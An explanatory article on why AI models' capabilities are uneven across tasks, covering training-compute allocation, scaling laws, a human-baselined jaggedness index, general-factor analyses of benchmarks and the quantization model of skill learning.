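# Why AI capabilities are uneven across tasks, and how far the allocation of training compute explains it

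## What uneven capability means, and how training compute is spent

Jaggedness is the unevenness of one AI model's capabilities across tasks, usually judged against how well people do the same tasks. A jagged model can be expert at one task and poor at another that most people find far easier. One explanation is that training uses a limited amount of computation, which developers and training algorithms distribute unevenly, and that the model gains skill in the areas where the computation is used.

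The models of 2026 do well on some very hard problems and fail some easy ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 elementary questions to 18 models from leading developers. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several developers get it wrong. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one leading model had already failed, so these figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions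 in general.

### Where the idea comes from

The observation is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is much easier to get computers to an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had a very long time to refine seeing and moving, which therefore feel effortless to us, but hardly any time to work on abstract thought.

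Moravec's paradox rests on less evidence than its fame suggests. Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers seldom talk about either group. Anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks, on which people and machines differ, will find that what is hard for one is easy for the other. A collection of surprising failures is a weak measure of jaggedness for the same reason.

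The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper on office work by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. The paper describes a frontier of AI capability, where AI does the tasks inside it easily but not others outside it that seem about as difficult. The researchers tested this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster. On a task the researchers had chosen to fall outside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to reach the correct answer.

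Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied "jagged" to the models themselves when he wrote of "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) credits him with the term, but *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives a fuller history. Three minutes after Karpathy's post, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants' study, replied with a link to the study, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across the phrase before.

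In *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy described models that solved complex mathematics problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger, or how many times the letter r occurs in "barrier". In people, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. He did not think the models' faults were fundamental, but he expected that fixing them would take more than scale. His examples soon became dated. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, researchers at the labs could already see that the next generation of models would count letters without trouble.

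Uneven capability is defined by comparison with people, and no single person is equally good at everything either. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes an index of jaggedness, counts a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. A theory about training compute can therefore explain only the model's side of the comparison, not why people find mugs easy and research mathematics hard.

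### Loss, gradients and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. The model's loss on a body of text is the average over its tokens.

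The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, which tells how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. In a gradient step the training program works out the gradient on a batch of text and moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. A training run consists of a great many such steps.

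Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A typical language model needs roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 operations, or 1.2 × 10^22.

Most of the tokens, at least at first, come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The data mixture is the proportions of web pages, computer code, books, mathematics and other kinds of text used in training. Every token takes about the same amount of compute to process, so the mixture also determines how compute is divided among these kinds of text. If mathematics makes up a tenth of the 200 billion tokens above, it gets a tenth of the operations.

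Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model writes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and gradient steps make the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when an automatic check decides whether an answer is correct. Mathematics suits the method because, as Mint notes, its answers are right or wrong. Compute is harder to account for than in pretraining, because it goes into writing the attempts as well as learning from them. A problem on which the model makes many long attempts can use far more compute than one it answers in a line.

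A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to resources. With compute C as the resource, the basic form is

loss = floor + A × C^(−b)

The floor is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used, largely because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant, and the scaling exponent b determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

In an invented but plausible example, the floor is 1.7, the present loss is 2.5 and the exponent is 0.1. Training can still remove the 0.8 above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies that 0.8 by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which leaves 0.64 and brings the loss to 2.34. Another factor of ten brings the loss to about 2.2. Halving the original 0.8 takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the compute would roughly halve it.

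Such a law usually describes the average loss over a whole mixture, and a smooth curve for the average is compatible with very different curves for the parts. In the example, the tenfold increase lowers the average loss by 0.16. The average would fall by the same amount if the loss on mathematics, which makes up a tenth of the tokens, stayed the same and the loss on everything else fell by 0.18.

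### Two senses of allocation

Allocation is how training compute is divided among data and tasks. The word covers two things that are easy to confuse because both can leave a model weak at the same task.

Developers set the mixture of training data, pick the tasks for reinforcement learning, define the rewards and decide how much compute each phase of training gets. OpenAI attributes its flagship model to years of research and to major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the work of making a model act as its developers and users intend). The available data also limits what developers can choose. Metz notes, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that the internet records what people do in the digital world and holds comparatively little about the physical one.

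Mathematics looks like an example of this kind of allocation. Mint reports that about five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of simple word problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. The same article says an internal OpenAI model has solved several hundred previously open problems in the past few weeks. In between, the companies used mathematics to train their models. This history fits the budget explanation but doesn't prove it, since total compute grew and training methods changed over the same years. Models may also improve unusually fast in mathematics for a given amount of compute because the answers can be checked.

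The training algorithm also affects how improvement is divided among tasks, even after the developers have fixed the data mixture. Suppose the mixture holds two tasks in shares p1 and p2, with losses L1 and L2. Training lowers the combined loss p1 × L1 + p2 × L2, whose gradient is the same weighted sum of the two tasks' gradients. If a step that improves one task has no effect on the other, then to a first approximation a plain gradient step lowers each task's loss in proportion to its share times the square of its gradient's length. If the shares are equal and the first task's gradient is three times as long as the second's, the first task's loss falls nine times as fast on the same amount of data.

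That ratio comes from the shape of the two losses at that moment, not from anyone's choice, and it changes as training goes on. The optimisers used in practice rescale the gradient, which would change the figure of nine, but they do not in general make progress on each task match its share of the data. Training on one task also improves another when their gradients point in similar directions, which researchers call transfer, and can make it worse when they point in opposite directions. A developer who notices the imbalance can change the data mixture to correct it, so the two kinds of allocation interact.

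*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses a small demonstration to show what can happen to a task that gets no training compute. Bhatia trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He drew a million random starting boards, solved them with a conventional program, and wrote out each solution as a line of symbols, with the board first, then the moves, then a full stop. After training, the model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 out of 3,000 it played exactly the same moves as the conventional program.

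Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to shift a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million draws will usually contain none. The developer's choice to train on random boards therefore left out the easiest puzzles as starting positions. Yet each of the million solutions passes through a board one move from the end. The model could finish from such a board after a long string of moves, but not when the board came at the start of the line. A person would see these as the same task, but the training data contained many examples of the first version and none of the second.

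The demonstration is limited evidence because it covers one small model and one puzzle. Even in this case, missing data is only part of the explanation. The model lacked examples of easy boards, but its skill on hard boards also failed to transfer to them, whereas a child who could solve the scrambled boards would need no practice to solve a nearly finished one.

### What remains to be settled

Any measure of how uneven current models are depends on which tasks are compared, which people set the standard, and what common scale is used to compare a score in mathematics with a score in counting mugs. Narayanan's objection to Moravec applies fully here.

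The unevenness may have causes other than allocation. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that models generalise far worse than people do and calls this "a very fundamental thing". Karpathy suspected that models lack knowledge of what they themselves know. If either is right, moving compute towards a weak task might improve performance on that task and leave the next one just as weak. Experiments that change the training mixture, or hold it fixed and add compute, can help to distinguish between these explanations.

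It is unclear whether more compute will make capabilities more even. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different pretraining data may do so, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may make them more uneven by pushing a model towards specific goals. Individual weaknesses can disappear quickly. In April 2026, The Indian Express reported that leading systems could not master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that untrained people can solve. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In the same announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency of action on 96% of the levels. But scores in research mathematics were also rising, and the gap between tasks narrows only if weak scores rise faster than strong ones.

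## How unevenness is measured

Nobody can compare a mathematics score out of 15 with a percentage on visual puzzles until both are on one scale. Morris and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, use human performance as the scale. They take the model's score on a task, subtract the average human score, and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average:

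z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A model with a z-score of 2 is two standard deviations above the average person, and one with a negative z-score is below average. Morris and colleagues then clip the z-scores at a limit C, which is 3 in their example, so scores above 3 become 3 and scores below −3 become −3. Clipping stops one extremely superhuman score from outweighing the others, and it gives a finite number for tasks that people cannot do at all. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest that it could be tied to a recognisable level, such as the top one in a thousand people, which is a z-score of about 3.1 if human scores follow a bell curve.

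The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N ]

The index is zero when a model outperforms people by the same margin on every task, or underperforms them by the same margin on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, when half the z-scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit. To track changes between generations of models, Morris and colleagues subtract the earlier generation's index from the later one's, so a negative result means that performance has become more even across tasks.

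The worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for strong school students. In ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, score | 13.20 | 41% |
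| Gemini 2.5 Pro, z-score | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, score | 14.25 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, z-score | 2.29 | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the z-scores. That gives an index of 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38, so by this measure the newer model is better on average and less uneven.

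Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and leave the measurement of real models to later work. Their caution is justified, because adding one task can reverse the result. If both models had a z-score of −2 on a third task, the index would rise slightly, from 1.70 for the older model to 1.76 for the newer one.

The ceilings of the two tests also contributed to the fall. Full marks correspond to a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 on AIME but 2.59 on ARC-AGI-1, so any large gain on ARC-AGI-1 was bound to bring the two scores closer. A model with full marks on both tests would still have an index of 0.47.

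### Accuracy, errors and log-odds

Even with the same tasks and no human baseline, a gap can shrink on one reasonable scale and grow on another. Suppose an older model gets 50% on one task and 90% on another, and its successor gets 90% and 99%. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 40 points to 9, but the ratio of the failure rate on the weaker task to that on the stronger one has grown from 5 to 10.

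Measuring the gap in log-odds gives a result similar to measuring it in error rates. The log-odds of a success rate are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, so they are 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. On this scale, the gap has grown from 2.20 to 2.40.

The best scale depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to know how much more work a model can finish needs the accuracy, while one who has to check its output needs the error rates. Log-odds are useful for studying what happens as models improve, because item response theory, a long-established theory of examinations, is built on them. In the theory's simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty.

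*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) fitted this theory to results from 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The models had up to a billion parameters. Estimated ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The method failed to capture a useful trend on three benchmarks because their questions were too alike to separate strong models from weak ones.

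If two questions differ in difficulty by 2.2, then in the simplest form of the theory every model's log-odds of answering them correctly also differ by 2.2, but the gap in accuracy depends on the model's ability. A very weak model might get 2% on the harder question and 14% on the easier one, a better model 25% and 75%, and a strong one 95% and 99%. The gap grows from 12 points to 50 and then shrinks to 4, even though the only change is a steady rise in one ability.

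Real benchmarks also differ in how sharply scores respond to ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark against its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general capability. Some curves are steeper than others, so the same increase in general capability can change one score a lot and another very little. Because S-shaped curves flatten near the top, convergence in accuracy on two tasks as both approach 100% is weak evidence that a model has become more even. Unevenness can also be measured with time horizons or gaps in loss, and each of these scales relates to ability in its own way.

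### Which tasks, and which people

Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose the tasks. The first is a list of human cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. It is short, with about ten to twenty categories, but may leave out skills that people lack. The second is a list of practical skills, which is easier for users to interpret but can be very long. One American catalogue has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third is to start from what people use AI for, which changes as the technology and the economy change.

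The index gives every task equal weight, so it depends on the mix of tasks as much as on their number. If the set for Gemini 3 Pro had nine mathematics tests with the same z-score and one visual test, its index would be 0.55 instead of 0.91. Broad categories can also hide unevenness, because a model that excels at reading charts but fails at counting mugs may get an average vision score.

The choice of benchmarks is rarely neutral either. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* speculates that benchmarks tend to attract attention when top models score poorly on them. Narayanan made a similar objection to Moravec's paradox.

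Changing the people the models are compared with has an equally large effect. The Gemini example compares the models with experts on mathematics and with people in general on the visual puzzles. Suppose instead that the mathematics baseline came from ordinary adults, who averaged 0.5 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 0.6 (both figures are invented). Both models' mathematics scores would then be more than 20 standard deviations above the human average. Without clipping, the index would rise from 11.1 to 11.2 between the generations, meaning the models had become more jagged. With clipping at 3, both mathematics scores would count as 3, and the index calculated from the same answers would fall from 2.01 to 1.26.

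Clipping creates another problem as models improve. Once a model passes the limit on every task, its index is zero, even if it is slightly better than the best people at one task and far better at another. That may suit a user who only wants to know where a model falls short of people, but it would mislead someone trying to find out where training compute had produced the most skill.

### One general factor

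A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on most others, which seems at first to contradict the idea that AI capabilities are uneven. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

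Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis. They start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum is the first principal component. Each further component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If the first component accounts for a large share of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, researchers call it a general factor, as psychologists do with human intelligence tests.

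*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to eight benchmarks and 77 models that had only been pretrained. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family of similarly built models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the same amount of compute produced different levels of capability in different families.

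Epoch AI's more recent analysis covers newer and harder benchmarks, on which the first component accounts for only about half of the variation. The second component is on the border of statistical significance. It is high for models that do well at agentic tasks (multi-step work with software tools) but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The author thinks this pattern matches Anthropic's priorities. If so, the component would weakly reflect how one developer allocated its training compute.

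In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied far more models, over 4,000 from a public leaderboard for openly available models. They preferred a description in which each model has one general ability plus a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks. General ability rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters. Of the six separate abilities, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, also clearly rose. The other five hardly changed with size once Hardy and colleagues adjusted for general ability, how each model was trained and who submitted it.

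Training choices mattered more for some of these separate abilities. Models with a form of instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) did much better on a test of following instructions than their general ability would suggest. They did worse on a test of reasoning about long stories, though that estimate was much less stable. Nobody assigned the training methods at random, so these are associations, not measured effects. They still suggest that a model's size largely sets its overall level of ability, while training does more to shape its relative strengths and weaknesses.

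*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models from ten labs on a test of software repair and a test of graduate-level science. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The slope of the relationship varied fivefold across labs.

The general factor may not be an ability at all. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it is mostly a proxy for model size. Methods that psychologists developed for people don't account for size, because human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count that varies a thousandfold. Hardy and colleagues' result fits this reading. If Kearns is right, the general factor mainly reflects the tendency of models with bigger training budgets to do better at most things, which would hold under many ways of dividing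 the budget.

An Epoch AI article offers two explanations for why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want many capabilities and developers pay for each of them. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, so a correlation between two benchmarks can't distinguish transfer from broad spending. The article treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

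### Why a general factor is compatible with jaggedness

Suppose three models take two tests. The weakest scores 10 on the first and 50 on the second, the next scores 20 and 60, and the best scores 30 and 70. The correlation between the tests is perfect, and a single component accounts for all the variation between the models. Yet each model scores 40 points lower on the first test than on the second.

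The method misses the gap because it first subtracts each test's average from the scores, which removes any weakness that all the models share. The averages here are 20 and 60, and after the subtraction both columns contain −10, 0 and 10.

Scores can be perfectly correlated even if the gap between them changes. If the three models scored 10 and 50, 20 and 70, and 30 and 90, the correlation would still be 1, but the gap would grow from 40 points to 60.

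The part that disappears is large in real data. Hardy and colleagues estimated that about 43% of the variation in scores on their leaderboard came from which benchmark a model was taking. They treat this variation as a nuisance to correct for, which is reasonable when the aim is to rank models, but it may be the most important part for studying jaggedness. Only a comparison with human scores can show how much of it is unevenness, because a benchmark on which every model does badly may be hard for people too. The factor analyses above include no human scores, so they cannot be used to make that comparison.

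A general factor therefore describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how one model's scores vary across tasks. A strong general factor does rule out the possibility that each model has its own random collection of strengths and weaknesses. The models in these studies mostly share their strengths and weaknesses, as one would expect if developers train on similar data with similar methods, or if some tasks are harder for this kind of system.

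### The trend over model generations

No one appears to have published the jaggedness index for a series of model generations on a broad, fixed set of tasks. The closest substitute is Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which studies how the general factor has changed. It covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the scores are missing. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation.

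Some of that comes from pooling old and new models. Newer models generally score higher than older ones, so any two benchmarks will correlate over a long enough span of years. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear trend over time, the share fell to 77%.

Krakauer also grouped the models by release period and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks within each group. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% over the following six months, and 64% from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. He interprets the fall as growing specialisation, but says the last period's four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can yield at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and usually much more.

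Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the general factor, with an average correlation of −0.24. Much of this follows arithmetically from removing the factor. The general factor here is close to a plain average of five benchmarks, so what remains after subtracting it must sum to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate positively after the subtraction, as do simple word problems and short programming tasks.

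A fall in the general factor, even a well-supported one, would show that models' profiles were becoming less alike. That could happen while each model's profile grew smoother, so it would not show that individual models were becoming more jagged.

Researchers also replace a benchmark with a harder one when most new models score above 90% on it, because it no longer separates them. Accuracy gaps between tasks shrink on a fixed set of tests as scores approach the maximum, but new gaps appear as researchers add tests that current models fail. A study would need a fixed, representative list of tasks to show convincingly how unevenness changes over time. Scores on most of those tasks would have to be far from the maximum, and the baseline would have to be the same group of people throughout.

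## Theory: skills learned in order of how often the data needs them

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) implies that training makes a model's abilities uneven even if no developer favours one task over another. It proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. This would explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as models and datasets grow even though some individual abilities appear abruptly, since the average combines many small jumps.

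They call such a skill a quantum (plural quanta), after the indivisible packets of energy in physics. A quantum might be a single fact, an algorithm, or a simple habit such as continuing a numbered list.

### From skill frequencies to a power law

The theory assumes that some skills reduce the loss more than others, and that a well-trained network acquires the most useful ones first. It also assumes that the frequencies with which predictions depend on the skills follow a power law. If k is a skill's rank, counting from the most frequent, the probability that a randomly chosen prediction depends on it is

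pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The constant α is positive, and a larger α makes frequency fall faster down the ranking. Dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all ranks k, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each prediction depends on at most one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model with the first n skills has a loss of a on the predictions they cover and b on the rest, so its average loss is

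Lₙ = a + (b − a) × (share of predictions that depend on a skill ranked below n)

That share is the sum of pₖ over all the missing skills. The area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n onwards, which is n^(−α)/α, gives a close approximation to the sum before division by ζ(α+1). Therefore

Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ(α+1))

This is a scaling law in the number of skills, with floor a and exponent α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large has room for ten times as many skills, so the exponent for parameters is also α. The derivation does not depend heavily on a and b being the same for every skill. Michaud and colleagues tried other choices and again got power laws, in one case with a small logarithmic correction.

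The exponent for training steps is smaller, because rarer skills also take longer to learn. If the gradient for a skill is proportional to the skill's frequency, the number of steps needed to learn it should be proportional to 1/pₖ, and therefore to k^(α+1). When the first skill takes T steps, the nth takes T × n^(α+1). After S steps, the model has

n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1))

skills, and putting this into the loss formula gives an exponent of α/(α+1). The size of the dataset has the same exponent if a model reads the data repeatedly and needs some fixed number of examples to learn each skill.

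### An example with α = 0.4

With α = 0.4, frequency is proportional to k^(−1.4), and ζ(1.4) is about 3.1.

| Rank of the skill | Share of predictions that depend on it | Steps needed, relative to the first skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 25 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 631 |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 15,849 |

Predictions depend on the 100th skill about 630 times less often than on the first, and the model needs about 630 times as many steps to learn it. Training for ten times as long multiplies the number of skills learned by 10^(1/1.4), or about 5.2. A model with 100 skills would then have about 518, and the share of predictions that need a skill it lacks would fall from about 13% to 6.6%.

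When the model has 100 skills, it has fully mastered the 90th and has not acquired the 110th at all, even though the 90th is only about a third more common. The 110th is missing because of how often the training data involves it and how long training lasted, not because anyone decided to leave it out.

This ranking does not depend on how difficult people find a skill. A fact that everyone knows but hardly anyone writes down may rank far below a calculus step that appears in many textbooks. In Bhatia's 15-puzzle experiment, solving the puzzle from a nearly solved board would have ranked near the bottom.

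Under the theory's assumptions, a skill that appears three times as often in the data mixture takes a third as many steps to learn. Training therefore produces an uneven profile of skills unless someone corrects for it.

Most tasks that people care about require several skills. If a task needs all of them at once, a model can't do it until it has learned the rarest one. If each skill improves the score separately, progress is gradual when the skills are far apart in the frequency ranking and abrupt when they are close together. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a new capability by estimating how often that capability would help predict the training text.

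### A dataset built to fit the theory

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues made an artificial dataset called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, whose position indicates which of 500 subtasks to do. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the remaining 100 digits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The network is given only inputs and answers, so it has to learn the three positions for each subtask separately. The k-th most common subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), so α was 0.4.

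The experiments used small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply, and the drops came roughly in order of frequency, with the most common subtasks first. The average loss across subtasks still fell as a smooth power law. Networks with more parameters or more data learned more of the subtasks. The results for parameters were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting values influenced which subtasks it learned. If so, two models with the same data and budget could differ in some of their weaknesses by chance.

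The measured exponents did not match the theory closely. The number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as p^(−0.81) rather than the predicted p^(−1), so the 100th subtask took roughly 185 times as long as the first instead of 631 times. The loss fell with the number of steps at an exponent of about 0.45, compared with the predicted 0.29. Faster learning of rare subtasks would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The limited number of subtasks probably also contributed to the difference, because the loss approaches zero once a network has learned all 500, whereas the theory assumes an endless supply.

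The experiment shows that a smooth scaling law can arise from learning individual skills abruptly. But the researchers built discrete skills and a power law into the data, so the result can't establish that language has this structure.

### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models from the research group EleutherAI. They measured the loss of seven models on about 10 million tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back. Across the six smaller models, the average loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and they left it out.

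If the theory's α is 0.083, skill frequencies in text are proportional to k^(−1.083), and the exponent for training steps should be 0.083/1.083, or about 0.077. The measured exponents ranged from 0.037 to 0.06, so the language models improved more slowly over training than predicted, while the parity networks had improved faster. Small models may run out of capacity before training ends, which would flatten their curves. Also, 0.083 describes the average loss, but the theory's power law applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, so the true α is larger if the floor is well above zero.

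The losses on individual tokens fit the simplest version of the theory poorly. If each prediction depended on one skill, the losses should cluster around two values, one for predictions whose skill the model has and one for the rest. Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common, and became more so in larger models, but the remaining losses had no second peak. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

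Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, which a model acquires at different scales. They call these tokens polygenic, after the term for traits that many genes influence, and call tokens that depend on one quantum monogenic. This explanation reconciles the theory with gradual curves but makes it much harder to refute, since any gradual curve could be the sum of many small steps. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process. They also had only one training run at each model size, so even the sharp drops might be noise.

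They also tried to identify the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, computed the gradient for each, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. The idea is that predictions that rely on the same internal mechanism should change the same parameters in the same direction. Many of the groups made sense. For example, one consisted of predictions of the next number in a sequence, even though the numbers differed.

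When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, against the −1.08 expected from the scaling of the loss. They count this as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But an uncertainty of 0.2 allows α to be between about 0.04 and 0.44, which covers both very slow and fairly fast scaling. On the parity dataset, where the true exponent is −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. The match is therefore weak evidence that skill frequencies in language follow the required power law.

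A post titled *neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* suggests how data could give rise to quanta, the separate skills that a model learns in order. It uses percolation theory, the part of physics that studies how random connections join things into clusters. It treats a dataset as either many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law or mainly one continuous structure. In the first case, the clusters would act as quanta. In the second, a larger model would approximate one smooth pattern more finely, and there would be no separate skills to learn in order.

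### Skills that compete for training

The quantization model assumes that a network learns skills in parallel, without one affecting another. Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues, including Michaud, questioned this in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). They trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had learned the common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, although the difference in frequency would suggest ten times as long. They call this pattern the Domino effect and explain it with three models, each simpler than the one before.

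The Geometry model represents each skill as a direction in the space of the network's parameters. A skill's level is how far the parameters have moved in that direction from their starting values. In one version, the loss is the sum of pᵢ × (1 − sᵢ)² over all skills, where pᵢ is the frequency of skill i and sᵢ is its level. The level is 0 at the start and 1 when the network has fully learned the skill.

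How the skills interact depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. With plain gradient descent and skill directions at right angles, each skill improves independently, and the time to learn the second skill grows roughly as 1/p₂, as in the quantization model. Sign gradient descent moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to set the direction. If the common skill contributes +0.9 to a parameter's gradient and the rare skill contributes −0.1, the total is +0.8, so the parameter moves in the direction that suits the common skill, just as it would without the rare skill. The rare skill can determine the sign only when the common skill's gradient has almost vanished. The delay then stays at about twice the common skill's learning time, however rare the second skill is. Adam, a widely used optimiser, falls between the two.

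When there are more skills than parameters, their directions can't all be at right angles, and improving one skill may damage another. In simulations with 10 parameters and up to 100 skills, some skills never developed, and some ended up worse than random guessing because frequent skills moved the parameters in the opposite direction. The quantization model has no such effect, because any missing skill in that model is one the network has not yet learned.

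The Resource model leaves out the parameters and describes the competition directly. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network has still to learn. Then

rate of progress on skill i = η × pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

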